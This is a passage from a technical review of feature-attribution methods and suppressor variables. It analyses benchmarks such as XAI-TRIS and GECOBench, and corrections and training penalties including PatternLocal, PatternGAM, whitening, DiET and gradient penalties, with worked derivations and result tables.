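A missing arrow can cause the opposite error. If patients who know they have diabetes eat smaller breakfasts, C is informative. A researcher who leaves out the arrow from diabetes to breakfast would simulate data without this association, and breakfast would wrongly get a value of zero. This mistake is easier to catch because the diagram implies that breakfast and diabetes are independent, which the researcher can check in the original data.

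### PatternGAM and cc-Shapley on the same examples

The log odds of diabetes in the breakfast example are 0.4·G − 0.16·C plus a constant, so a GAM can represent them exactly. PatternGAM's refit flattens the breakfast curve and halves the slope for the reading to 0.2. It can do this without a causal diagram because it never holds one feature fixed while fitting another. For the same reason, it gives a reading of 140 the same curve value whatever the patient ate, whereas the cc-Shapley value for the reading depends on the breakfast.

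The methods differ more when features interact. The table shows the case where the light is on and the message is 1. The PatternGAM column gives the covariance score for a model with a pair term.

| Example | PatternGAM | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Two switches and a light | 1 for the pair, 0 for each switch alone | 0.25 for each switch |
| Transmitted bit, key and message | 1 for the pair, 0 for the bit and the key alone | 0.25 for the bit, 0 for the key |

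PatternGAM correctly identifies both pairs but cannot single out the key, because the data are the same in both rows. cc-Shapley can do so only because it uses the diagram. But it requires causal knowledge that may not exist for the disease in question, whereas PatternGAM requires an additive or polynomial model, which a researcher can choose before training.

Neither PatternGAM nor cc-Shapley faithfully describes an arbitrary network. PatternGAM's covariance score depends on the size of the model's own curves, but the refit removes much of this dependence. The cc-Shapley values describe the process that produced the data, so two networks with very different errors would get the same explanation. Martin and Haufe consider replacing the target with the network's output, which would be a reasonable approximation for an accurate network. But adding the output to the diagram as an effect of all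 the features would not remove collider bias between the features. They also tried the breakfast example with the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues (2020), which explain the model's output. Breakfast again got a negative value, because changing the recorded breakfast changes the output even when breakfast has nothing to do with the disease.

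## Benchmarks with planted answers

The derivations mostly concern models that have two or three features and cancel the disturbance completely. A trained network with thousands of inputs may not cancel it completely, so researchers also test the corrections on artificial data, where they can compare each explanation with a ground-truth mask. The main benchmark of this kind is *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a collection of small greyscale images that contain Tetris shapes.

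### The XAI-TRIS images

Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks. The two shapes used are a T and an L. A network has to assign each image to one of two classes. The task has four versions, each with 40,000 images.

| Task | What the image contains | What determines the class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to noise | Which shape is present |
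| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the noise | Which shape is present |
| XOR | Both shapes, each either added to the noise or subtracted from it | Whether the two signs match |
| Moved and rotated | One smaller shape at a random place and angle, added to noise | Which shape is present |

Except in the multiplicative task, the image is a weighted sum:

image = α·shape + (1 − α)·noise

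A higher α makes the shape clearer. In the multiplicative task, the image is (1 − α·shape)·noise, so the shape weakens the noise it covers. A pixel's average value is then the same in both classes and only its spread differs, which a linear model cannot detect.

The mask consists of the pixels that the shapes cover. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Clark and colleagues describe this mask as equivalent to the statistical definition of relevance in the three tasks with fixed positions. But for XOR, the equivalence holds only for the pixels as a group, because a single pixel carries no information about the class. The benchmark's standard is therefore somewhat broader than the statistical association property.

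The images have three kinds of background. The first is white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. Clark and colleagues made the second, correlated noise, by blurring white noise with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The third consists of greyscale versions of ImageNet photographs.

Blurring creates suppressors because it makes nearby pixels share their noise. With this filter, the noise at two pixels has a correlation of about 0.85 if they are 8 pixels apart and 0.37 if they are 20 apart. A pixel just outside the T has no association with the class, but its value is a good measure of the noise inside the T. By the formula for the Gaussian example, a model can use even a single pixel to remove 73% of the noise variance at another if their noise has a correlation of 0.85.

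The accuracies are consistent with the model using the background to cancel noise. In the linear task, logistic regression classified 89.7% of the images correctly on white noise with α at 0.03, and all of them on correlated noise with α at only 0.02. This doesn't prove that the model used the background, because it could also cancel noise by comparing the bright centre of a shape with its softened edge, both of which lie inside the mask.

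XAI-TRIS also does not specify how strongly each background pixel acts as a suppressor. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), which describes a platform for running such benchmarks, contrasts it in this respect with the older linear benchmark of Wilming and colleagues. In the older benchmark, the signal is two blobs on the left of an 8 by 8 image, and the distractor is two blobs along the top. They overlap in one corner. Importance on the top right blob is therefore clearly due to suppression, whereas importance outside the mask in XAI-TRIS could be due to suppression or to a noisy explanation.

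### Scoring an explanation

The benchmark ignores the signs of the importance scores and compares their sizes with the mask in three ways. If the mask contains k pixels, precision is the share of the k top-ranked pixels that lie inside it. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance the importance would have to move to be spread evenly over the mask, divided by the image's diagonal of about 89 pixels. The importance mass error (IME) is the share of importance outside the mask. Clark and colleagues report one minus the EMD and one minus the IME, so higher is better. Gjølbye and colleagues report both as errors, so lower is better, and the scores below use their convention.

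The EMD and the IME can differ considerably. Suppose half of an explanation's importance is on the background, outside the mask. The EMD penalty for moving it to the mask is about 0.05 if it is 9 pixels away and about 0.25 if it is 45 pixels away. The IME is 0.5 in both cases. This matters for suppressors because the most useful ones are right beside the shape, where the EMD penalty is smallest.

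The EMD also penalises some correct explanations. In the linear task, a network can classify every image by looking only at where the T may appear. An accurate explanation would mark only those pixels and have an IME of zero. But the mask also includes the position of the L, so the EMD requires half of the importance to move there. If the shapes are 40 pixels apart, the penalty is about 0.22, nearly as much as for putting half of the importance on distant background. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only part of the mask and that an explanation marking only that part is equally correct. They added the mass-based score for this reason.

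### Edge detectors as a baseline

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They adjusted α until the models reached an average accuracy of at least 80%, and explained only images that the models classified correctly. For comparison, they included four maps that don't depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors.

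No attribution method was best throughout, and most did worse on correlated noise than on white noise. On correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them in the XOR task and the task with moved shapes. This became the benchmark's best-known finding, but it is partly due to the blurred backgrounds, which have no sharp edges, so the only edges belong to the shapes. Clark and colleagues also advise caution about the moved shapes, because they had to make those shapes very visible for the networks to reach the required accuracy.

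The explanations also varied between networks that were about equally accurate. For moved shapes on correlated noise, the fully connected network was correct 99.5% of the time and the convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's explanations matched the masks much better. A user comparing only the networks' accuracy would not expect this difference.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two corrections that existed at the time, did well in the linear task but generally not in the non-linear ones. They did worse when the shapes moved than when they stayed in place. This fits the fact that both methods learn one fixed pattern per neuron. In a fully connected network, each pattern in the lowest layer covers the whole image, and a pattern averaged over many positions no longer shows a T.

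They did best in the XOR task, where both shapes are always present in the same place. When Clark and colleagues scored the share of importance inside the mask, PatternAttribution clearly beat every other method in three cases: the linear task with logistic regression and with the fully connected network, and the XOR task with the fully connected network. All three used white noise, which contains no suppressors of the kind that blurring creates, so these results are weak evidence that PatternAttribution solves the problem it was meant to solve. The convolutional network has no XOR result because the version these methods required did not train reliably.

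### PatternLocal on the same tasks

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, XOR and moved-shape tasks, with white and correlated noise, but left out the multiplicative task and the photographic backgrounds. They used 64 by 64 images, again 40,000 per data set, with 36,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 2,000 for the final test. Every network had to exceed 90% accuracy. In the main comparison, they explained a fully connected network pixel by pixel, at a range of signal strengths.

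PatternLocal clearly led in the XOR task with both kinds of noise and in the moved-shape task with white noise. For moved shapes with correlated noise, it did much better than the other attribution methods, but the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the sharp outlines of the shapes, and the filters lost this advantage in their tests on brain scans with blurry artificial lesions. The paper plots the scores as curves and gives no table of values, so the exact size of the lead is hard to state.

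The appendix adds that the improvement in the example maps was most marked on white noise. This is surprising for a method designed to remove suppressors, since white noise has none. The formula for the activation pattern suggests an explanation, which Gjølbye and colleagues do not discuss. The pattern multiplies the surrogate's weights by the covariances between pixels. In the XOR task, all the pixels of the T brighten and darken together, so each of them gets the combined weight of the whole T. With equal kernel weights, the scores before rescaling are

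pixel in the T: (sum of the weights on the T) + v·wj

background pixel: v·wj

Here wj is the pixel's own weight and v is the noise variance relative to the shape variance. The shapes would therefore appear in the explanation even if the surrogate's weights were random. At α = 0.2, which Gjølbye and colleagues use in several examples, v is about 2. Each shape covers about 256 pixels, so the two together cover an eighth of the image. Random weights put 87.5% of the importance outside the mask. Their activation pattern puts only about 46% there, and this improvement comes entirely from the training images.

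Correlated noise removes this advantage because the covariances also spread each weight over the surrounding background. The pattern computed from random weights then puts about 87% of the importance outside the mask, no better than the weights themselves. A pattern scores well here only if the surrogate's weights nearly cancel the shared noise, as they do in the three-feature XOR example. PatternLocal's lead on XOR images with correlated noise is therefore better evidence that the correction works than its lead on those with white noise.

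When the shapes move, no group of pixels brightens and darkens together in every image, so the covariances relate each pixel only to its neighbours. Multiplying by them blurs the explanation. On correlated noise, the blur is wide unless the surrogate cancels the noise well, which may be another reason edge filters performed about as well as PatternLocal there.

Simplifying the images before explaining them affected LIME's results more than PatternLocal's. LIME did much better with a low-rank approximation, which describes each image as a combination of a few typical patterns, but worse with square patches. PatternLocal was fairly stable, except that the low-rank version did worse for moved shapes on correlated noise. LIME's gain suggests that any method that restricts explanations to patterns common in the data may provide some of PatternLocal's benefit.

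### Mixing white and correlated noise

The most direct test of suppression in the paper changes only the background. Gjølbye and colleagues kept α at 0.2 in the XOR task and mixed the two kinds of noise:

noise = β·(correlated noise) + (1 − β)·(white noise)

As β rose from 0 to 1, every other method's explanations got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about as good, so its lead over LIME grew. This held for the EMD, the IME and the mean squared error, which compares the explanation with the mask pixel by pixel.

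This is good evidence that the correction deals with correlated backgrounds, because the shapes and the task stayed the same. It is hard to tell how much correlation PatternLocal can tolerate, though, because the correlation doesn't rise evenly with β. If both kinds of noise have the same variance, the noise in neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.06 at β = 0.2, 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 0.94 at β = 0.8. Unless one rescales the mixture, its total variance at β = 0.5 is also half that of either noise alone, which makes the shapes easier to see.

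The XOR task also suits PatternLocal because its shapes never move and the pixels are correlated in the same way in every image. Repeating the experiment with shapes in different positions would show whether the stability depends on this. Whitening the data, which removes correlations between features before training, is another way to test the role of suppressors.

### Tuning against the answers

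Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings with a search of 200 trials. In each trial, they explained the validation images with one combination of settings and measured the average EMD between the explanations and the masks. They repeated the search for every task, kind of noise, signal strength and network. The final test used separate images, so the settings were not tuned to them, but the search used the correct answers to the same task, which users with real data lack.

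The methods also had unequal room for improvement:

| Method | Settings in the search |
|---|---|
| Saliency, DeepLift, Guided Backprop | None |
| Sobel and Laplace filters | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Number of steps and rule for averaging the gradients |
| GradientShap, an approximation of Shapley values from gradients | Number of samples and amount of added noise |
| LIME | Kernel width |
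| PatternLocal | LIME's kernel width, and the width, shape and penalty of its own regression |

The search could improve Integrated Gradients only slightly, because that method's settings only affect how accurately it calculates the same average. PatternLocal's ridge penalty also had no effect in the main experiment, because rescaling the maps cancels it out. PatternLocal still had three useful settings, and LIME had one.

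The kernel width matters most. In the earlier calculation for the three-feature XOR example, widening the kernel from 0.5 to 30, the two ends of the search range, reduces the suppressor's score from 69% of the first feature's score to 0.1%. A search guided by the masks will find the widths that remove the suppressor. The benchmark therefore shows that good settings exist for these tasks, but not that a user would find them without the masks.

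Gjølbye and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating the comparison with settings chosen for the lowest mean squared error instead of the lowest EMD. They used 8 by 8 images, with 10,000 per data set, and reported the EMD, the IME and the squared error for both fully connected and convolutional networks. This checks whether a method's rank depends on tuning and testing it with the same measure. It does not address the lack of masks in practice, because the squared error needs the mask too. It also does not equalise the number of settings, and results on 64 pixels may not carry over to 4,096. In the original XAI-TRIS tests, LIME produced almost no meaningful maps at the larger size but did better on the small images.

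It would be more informative to choose one combination of settings on the XOR images and apply it unchanged to the moved shapes, or to choose settings without masks, for example by how stable the explanation is. The search could also vary how much the gradient maps are blurred, so that the untuned methods had a comparable chance. The EXACT platform hides its test images and masks from people who submit methods, which prevents tuning on those images. But the code that generates the XAI-TRIS images and masks is public, so anyone can still tune a method on new images from the same task.

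### PatternGAM and a revised distance

Clark and colleagues also used XAI-TRIS to test PatternGAM, the correction for additive models. They report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of the model's curves. For this test they changed the EMD so that it no longer penalises an explanation for leaving out part of the mask. One way to do this is to measure only how far the importance outside the mask must move to reach the nearest mask pixel. In the earlier example of a network that detects only the T, the distance would then fall from 0.22 to zero.

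The revised distance is fairer to models that use only part of the mask, but it also gives very sparse explanations better scores. A map that marks a single pixel of the T scores perfectly. The revised distance therefore measures only false positives, much like the IME, but it still penalises those near the mask less than those far from it.

PatternGAM's results also concern a different kind of model from PatternLocal's. An additive model with one curve per pixel can solve the linear task, and it can detect the changed spread in the multiplicative task with U-shaped curves. It cannot solve XOR without pair terms, and there are 2,016 possible pairs in an 8 by 8 image and almost 8.4 million in an image of 4,096 pixels. Success with PatternGAM supports the correction for problems that additive models can represent, but it does not make an existing image network easier to explain.

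### A tabular benchmark without suppressors

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested a different filter on artificial tables instead of images. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which combinations of features the model's gradients usually respond to together. If g is the gradient for one training case, the matrix is the average of g·gᵀ over all of them:

M = (1/n) Σ gi·giᵀ

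The method discards directions of M with less than 1% of the strength of the strongest. It then multiplies the gradient for the case being explained by the remaining matrix. This removes gradient directions that rarely occur in the training data, which are often due to chance. Finally, it multiplies each entry of the result by the feature's distance from its average.

Katakam created three tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. The class depended on five or six features, and the others were independent noise. One task was linear, one was non-linear with few relevant features, and in the third, features acted mainly through products such as x0·x1. Katakam used default settings throughout and averaged the results over four repetitions. The table gives the share of importance that each method assigned to noise features, which corresponds to the IME.

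| Method | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Input times gradient | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

AGOP-IxG was best in every column, but no method did well in the interaction task, where giving all 20 features equal scores would put about 70% of the total on noise. AGOP-IxG also ranked the features most accurately. At picking the top features, LIME was slightly better in the linear task, with 91.5% correct against 89.5%, and SHAP matched AGOP-IxG in the sparse task. AGOP-IxG took at most 0.1 seconds per data set, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

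These noise features are independent of the relevant features, so they are not suppressors. A model cannot use them to cancel anything, and an ideal model would ignore them. The filter can fail completely on actual suppressors. In a linear model, every gradient equals the weights, so multiplying by M only rescales them. In the heartbeat example, with readings of 4 and 3 and averages of zero, the second channel still gets 43% of the importance, as with Integrated Gradients.

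In the XOR example with a suppressor, the filter can even increase the suppressor's share of the attribution. At the input where the two signals are 2 and 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5). Averaging over the population and multiplying by M gives (−1, 3.5, 4.5), so the suppressor's share of the total rises from 37.5% to 50%. The suppressor has the largest entry in the direction that dominates these gradients, (−1, 1, 2). This happens because a good model uses the suppressor consistently, and the filter strengthens any feature that a model uses in this way.

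The planted answers are also calculated in much the same way as AGOP-IxG's attributions. Katakam calculated each feature's correct importance by multiplying its value, or its distance from the average, by the gradient of the true score function. AGOP-IxG multiplies the same kind of distance by a filtered gradient. A benchmark that defined importance by Shapley values might give a different ranking.

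The advantage disappeared on real data. Katakam applied the RemOve And Retrain test to census records for predicting income and to credit card records for predicting default. All five methods scored within 0.01 of each other on both data sets. AGOP-IxG came last on the census data and third on the credit data. Katakam concludes that no method is best in every setting and suggests that software should let users choose. The test ranks features for the whole data set and rewards methods for marking suppressors, so it could not have confirmed the low false-positive rates from the artificial tables.

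### Whether the mask describes the network

A mask records where the designers put the class information, but the network may have used less or more than this. Clark and colleagues write in their account of EXACT that a model should ideally learn only the patterns in the mask, but that models in practice also use suppressors. Their evidence is the explanations that the models produce. This evidence is circular if the same explanations are then judged by the mask, because importance assigned to the background could come from the network or from a faulty method.

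Benchmark designers can test whether a network uses the background by keeping the pixels inside the mask and replacing the rest with the background of another image. This test doesn't need an attribution method. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the network had been using the background or was at least sensitive to it, but the fall could also come from the artificial edge where the two images meet. Comparing several ways of blending the images would help to separate the two causes.

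If the network uses the background, an explanation that marks it may be faithful and still score badly. A high score for PatternLocal on correlated noise therefore means that its explanation leaves out something the network uses, as the statistical association property requires. Wilming and colleagues showed that deletion tests reward explanations for marking suppressors. A deletion test would therefore probably rank the methods differently than scoring against the mask does, and neither ranking would be wrong.

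Katakam's tables have the same problem. The networks classified 100% of the training cases correctly but only 84% to 92% of new ones, because the labels contained random errors. To reproduce random errors, a network must have memorised individual cases, possibly using the noise features. Katakam accepts that importance on noise features may be accurate when the network gives a wrong answer, and excludes those cases, but the same memorised details can also influence a correct answer. The planted importance is also based only on the score of the winning class, which a network can lower in response to evidence for another class.

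A map can also match the mask without describing the network. The shapes in the linear and XOR tasks are always in the same place, so a fixed picture of them would get a perfect score for any network, including an untrained one. The Laplace filter can similarly pick out shapes that have been moved, without using the network. In slides from 2026, Clark and colleagues describe a related effect in photographs of cats and dogs. Attribution methods gave importance to visible watermarks even when the network had been trained on pictures without any. They conclude that attribution methods often highlight what stands out in an image, and that this is a problem for existing benchmarks.

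Randomising the network's weights, as in the sanity checks for PatternAttribution, would help to detect such cases. A method that explains the network should lose most of its score when the network no longer works. The calculation with random surrogate weights suggests that PatternLocal would keep part of its score on white noise and lose it on correlated noise. Gjølbye and colleagues do not include a randomisation control, and a score against the mask is not enough to show that the explanation depends on the model.

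## Experiments that change the data or the training

PatternLocal and PatternGAM correct the explanation of a trained model without changing the model. Other researchers change the data or the training, hoping that ordinary attribution methods will then produce fewer false positives. The simplest change is whitening, which replaces the features with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, each with a variance of 1. In a linear model, a suppressor helps only through its correlations with other features, so removing those correlations should make it useless to the model.

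### Whitening the benchmark images

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried this on the 8 by 8 version of the XAI-TRIS images, with 10,000 images for each of the four tasks. They blurred the background noise with a filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. They applied five transforms to the blurred images and trained a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each transformed set. Every model had to reach 80% accuracy. They ran 16 attribution methods on the trained models.

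All five transforms produce one new feature per pixel, so the scores still form a heat map. Sphering rotates the data onto its main directions of variation, scales each direction to a variance of 1 and rotates the data back. Optimal signal preservation does the same with the correlation matrix in place of the covariance matrix. Symmetric orthogonalisation aims to change the features as little as possible and is the same as sphering if the data have a mean of zero. Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels row by row and subtracts the part of each pixel's value that can be predicted from earlier pixels. Partial regression subtracts the part that can be predicted from all the other pixels. It is not strictly a whitening method, because its results can still be correlated.

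On average, sphering, optimal signal preservation and symmetric orthogonalisation brought the precision and EMD scores nearly back to the level for white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. The gains varied across attribution methods and models. When Clark and colleagues compared all 16 methods with and without symmetric orthogonalisation, EMD improved only slightly and the methods ranked in roughly the same order.

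Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with suppressors. Whitening a blurred image also sharpens it, so the shape stands out more in the network's input. Methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, could score better for that reason alone. *Feature salience* (2026) shows how much the representation of the input can matter. It compares networks trained on images without watermarks, with watermarks that depend on the class, and with watermarks that appear regardless of class. Attribution methods behaved much like edge detectors in these tests, and they gave the watermarks far less importance when small numbers stood for bright pixels, even though reversing the brightness scale doesn't change the information in an image.

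### Where the suppressor goes

Clark and colleagues also calculated how each transform changes the best linear classifier for the Gaussian example. They concluded that only partial regression gives the suppressor a weight of zero, and that it would not do so with more than two features. Yet partial regression was one of the two least effective transforms in their experiments.

The table shows the new features when the noise terms have a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 1. The table's values follow from the definitions of the transforms and do not come from the paper.

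| Transform | New first feature | New second feature | Size of second weight relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x1 | x2 | 80% |
| Sphering | 0.80·x1 − 0.30·x2 | 1.18·x2 − 0.30·x1 | 37% |
| Optimal signal preservation | 0.82·x1 − 0.36·x2 | 1.16·x2 − 0.25·x1 | 31% |
| Cholesky, starting with x1 | 0.71·x1 | 1.21·x2 − 0.49·x1 | 69% |
| Cholesky, starting with x2 | 0.86·x1 − 0.69·x2 | x2 | 0% |
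| Partial regression, before scaling | x1 − 0.8·x2 | x2 − 0.4·x1 | 0% |

The last row shows why the second feature gets zero weight. The preprocessing has already subtracted the noise, so the new first feature, x1 − 0.8·x2, is exactly what the best classifier computed from the original data. Clark and colleagues do not make this point, but it changes what their result means, because the preprocessing and the classifier together still use x2. A broken x2 sensor would harm the predictions as much as before. A heat map would show importance only at the first position, which a reader would take to mean x1, but tracing that importance back to the original readings gives x1 and x2 weights of 1 and −0.8 again.

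This holds for every transform in the table because each one can be undone, so the best linear classifier computes the same function of the original readings. For the same reason, whitening does not reduce accuracy in this example.

The non-zero weights in the other rows are not false positives for the new features. When features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, a linear model's weights are proportional to its activation pattern. Sphering mixes some of x1 into the second feature, which is then associated with the label, so it should have some weight. That weight is misleading only if the reader thinks the second feature is still x2.

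The table's result for Cholesky whitening also differs from the paper's. Clark and colleagues report a non-zero weight for the suppressor when the transform starts with x2, but their formula appears to leave the class averages in the original order. The weight is zero when the averages are reordered too. Choosing this order would require knowing which feature is the suppressor.

Nor does the zero from partial regression depend on having only two features. If no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, the best linear weight for new feature j is proportional to

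(Σ⁻¹)jj · (difference between the class averages of xj)

The first factor is always positive, so every feature with the same average in both classes gets a weight of zero, however many features there are. Partial regression therefore has the same effect as the activation pattern, but it changes the data instead of the weights.

Partial regression's poor results on the images must have other causes. In the XOR and multiplicative tasks, every pixel has the same average in both classes, so the linear theory is no help. The blurring is also very strong for such small images. The noise in neighbouring pixels has a correlation of about 0.97, and the other 63 pixels together predict each pixel's noise almost perfectly. Very little remains after the subtraction, and estimation errors easily distort it. Clark and colleagues suggest that partial regression did badly because it does not fully decorrelate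 the pixels.

### Penalising gradients in marked regions

A penalty during training can stop a network from using a feature at all. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and then penalise the network for having large gradients there. Their loss function is

L = −Σn Σk ynk·log ŷnk + λ1·Σn Σd (And · ∂/∂xnd Σk log ŷnk)² + λ2·Σi θi²

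The first term is the usual prediction error, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of that class. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the expert marked feature d as irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise, so only gradients on marked features count. The third term penalises large network weights θ.

Their image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square reveals the digit, but in the test images it is random. The network's test accuracy was 96% on ordinary digits and 55% on the altered ones. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored accuracy to the ordinary level. A second test combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either could predict the label. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower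 measurements from the test data. When they trained the network with the penalty, removing those measurements made almost no difference.

The strength of the penalty, λ1, is hard to choose by accuracy on held-out data, because those data often contain the same misleading feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about equally large. They also found that the penalty works with few annotations. In one test, two rules classified a set of small artificial images equally well, and the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 5% of the images made it switch to the other rule, and 50 marked images were enough if every training batch included them.

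The method proposed for users without annotations is to train a series of networks. Each new network is penalised wherever the previous ones had their largest gradients, and an expert chooses among the results. One round was enough to stop the network relying on the grey squares. The method would work badly with a suppressor, because a network uses the suppressor together with the informative feature. In the Gaussian example, the gradient for x2 is 80% as large as the gradient for x1. The usual cutoff, 67% of the largest gradient, would mark both features for the penalty, and the next network would have nothing useful left.

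### Later penalties and their results

A gradient describes the network only at one point. The network can therefore satisfy the penalty by being flat at every training example, yet still change steeply between them and keep the dependence. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) introduces R4, which penalises importance throughout a small region around each training example by approximating the search for the worst point in that region. R4 outperformed earlier methods on all the data sets tested, including Decoy MNIST and a shortcut task based on medical images, and it worked with annotations on only 20% of the training examples.

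*Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses a different kind of attribution. During training, it searches for a compact part of the input that preserves the network's current prediction when the rest is masked, and encourages that part to lie inside a region chosen by people, such as a box around the object. This avoids penalising everything outside the box, but it could also miss suppressors. In the Gaussian example, replacing x2 with zero preserves the predicted class in about 85% of cases. In those cases, the method could select x1 alone and leave the network's use of x2 unchanged.

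Explanations can look better after training even when the network has changed little, so heat maps alone can make a training method seem more helpful than it is. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared several ways of using annotations in training, on images with artificial shortcuts. Penalties on attributions raised importance mass, a measure of agreement with the annotations, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using the annotations to create altered training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

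### Erasing distractors

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, do not need an expert to mark irrelevant regions. Their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), learns a mask for each image while adapting a copy of the network to ignore whatever the mask removes. It alternates between two steps:

Mask step: minimise ‖m‖₁ + λ1·‖f(x) − f(xm)‖₁

Network step: minimise ‖f(x) − f(xm)‖₁ + λ2·‖f0(x) − f(x)‖₁

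Here m is the mask, f is the adapted network and f0 is the original. The image xm keeps the pixels the mask selects and replaces the rest with a uniform colour. The mask step looks for a small set of pixels that leaves the output unchanged. The network step makes the output depend less on the erased pixels while keeping it close to the original network's output.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on handwritten digits surrounded by smaller digits and patches of noise, and on chest X-rays with a faint noise patch added to every healthy case. They compared the pixels each method ranked most important with the pixels known to be relevant, and measured the overlap as a share of all the pixels in either set. DiET scored 0.46 on the digits and 0.82 on the X-rays, compared with 0.39 and 0.53 for FullGrad, the best of the other methods. The adapted networks gave the same prediction as the originals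 in at least 99.5% of cases.

Two networks can make the same predictions using different features, so a DiET map may not explain the original network. The X-ray test is also unusual because its planted answer, the noise patch alone, covers only what the network uses rather than everything informative in the image. The lungs are also associated with pneumonia, so the statistical association property would allow an explanation to mark them as important. Bhalla and colleagues exclude them because the network relied entirely on the patch. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patch to the pneumonia cases.

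Despite its name, the method is not designed to erase suppressors. Bhalla and colleagues define the signal as the smallest part of the input that preserves the probability of each label, and they require that the remainder carry no information about the label. x2 is relevant in the Gaussian example under this definition, as it is under the one used in the knockoff methods, so an ideal mask would keep the suppressor. Kindermans and colleagues would call the noise in x2 a distractor, so the two papers use "distractor" differently.

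### Penalising correlated curves

For additive models, *Curve Your Enthusiasm* penalises concurvity, which means that the model's curves are correlated with one another after each has transformed its own feature. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ·R, where R is the average size of the correlation over all pairs of curves:

R = average over pairs i, j of |corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|

The paper does not discuss suppressors, but the penalty attacks the very correlations they need. Suppose the model minimises squared error, and the target and all the curves have a mean of zero. Adding a curve fs for a suppressor then changes the error by

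Var(fs) − 2·Cov(y, fs) + 2·Σi Cov(fi, fs)

The second term is zero because the suppressor is independent of the target. Only the last term can be negative, which is how the suppressor normally helps. If the penalty makes all the curves uncorrelated, the last term is zero too, and any non-flat curve for the suppressor makes the predictions worse. A fully decorrelated additive model would therefore not use suppressors.

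A weak penalty might not achieve this. Correlation does not depend on a curve's scale, so halving the suppressor's slope leaves the penalty unchanged. In the Gaussian example, if the curves for x1 and x2 are straight lines, their absolute correlation is 0.57 as long as neither slope is zero.

The penalty also removes informative features that duplicate others. In one of the paper's tests, the target equalled x1, and a second feature, x2, had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The penalised model usually kept x1. When the two features were identical, it kept one of them arbitrarily.

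On California house-price data, the penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the prediction error on held-out data rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The importance scores also became more consistent across 60 training runs. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. Such cancellation is typical of suppression, but it can also occur when two features are redundant, and the correct attributions for these data are unknown.

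### Which tests contain suppressors

Most of this evidence concerns features that differ from suppressors in an important way.

| Test | Feature the explanation should not mark | Associated with the label in training? | Helps cancel noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-TRIS with blurred noise | Background near the shape | No | Yes |
| Decoy MNIST | Grey square | Yes | No |
| Flowers and tumours | Flower measurements | Yes | No |
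| Digits with distractors | Smaller digits and noise patches | No | Not by design |

Only the whitening experiment contains suppressors by design. The grey squares and flower measurements are shortcuts, so marking them is a true positive under the statistical association property. A penalty that works on shortcuts should also reduce the use of suppressors, because it acts on any feature that the expert marks. But reducing the use of suppressors, as in the heartbeat example, would probably make predictions worse rather than better.

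### Which layers of a language model to train

False positives can also come from earlier training on other data. Developers first train large language models on general text, then adapt some or all of the models' layers to a particular task. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) examined how the choice of layers to adapt affects explanations of the language model BERT.

Two data sets use 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books, each rewritten in a female, a male and a non-binary version. The model had to identify the version. In one data set, every gendered word changes between versions. In the other, only the words that refer to the subject change, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The remaining words are the same in all three versions and carry no information about the label, so a correct explanation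 marks only the changed words.

The layers fall into three groups. The embeddings turn each word into a list of numbers, the attention layers combine information from different words, and the output layer makes the classification. The last row of the table shows a much smaller network that had not been trained on any other text.

| What Wilming and colleagues trained | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, only subject words changed |
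|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Output layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Output layer, and embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Output layer, and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Output layer, existing embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

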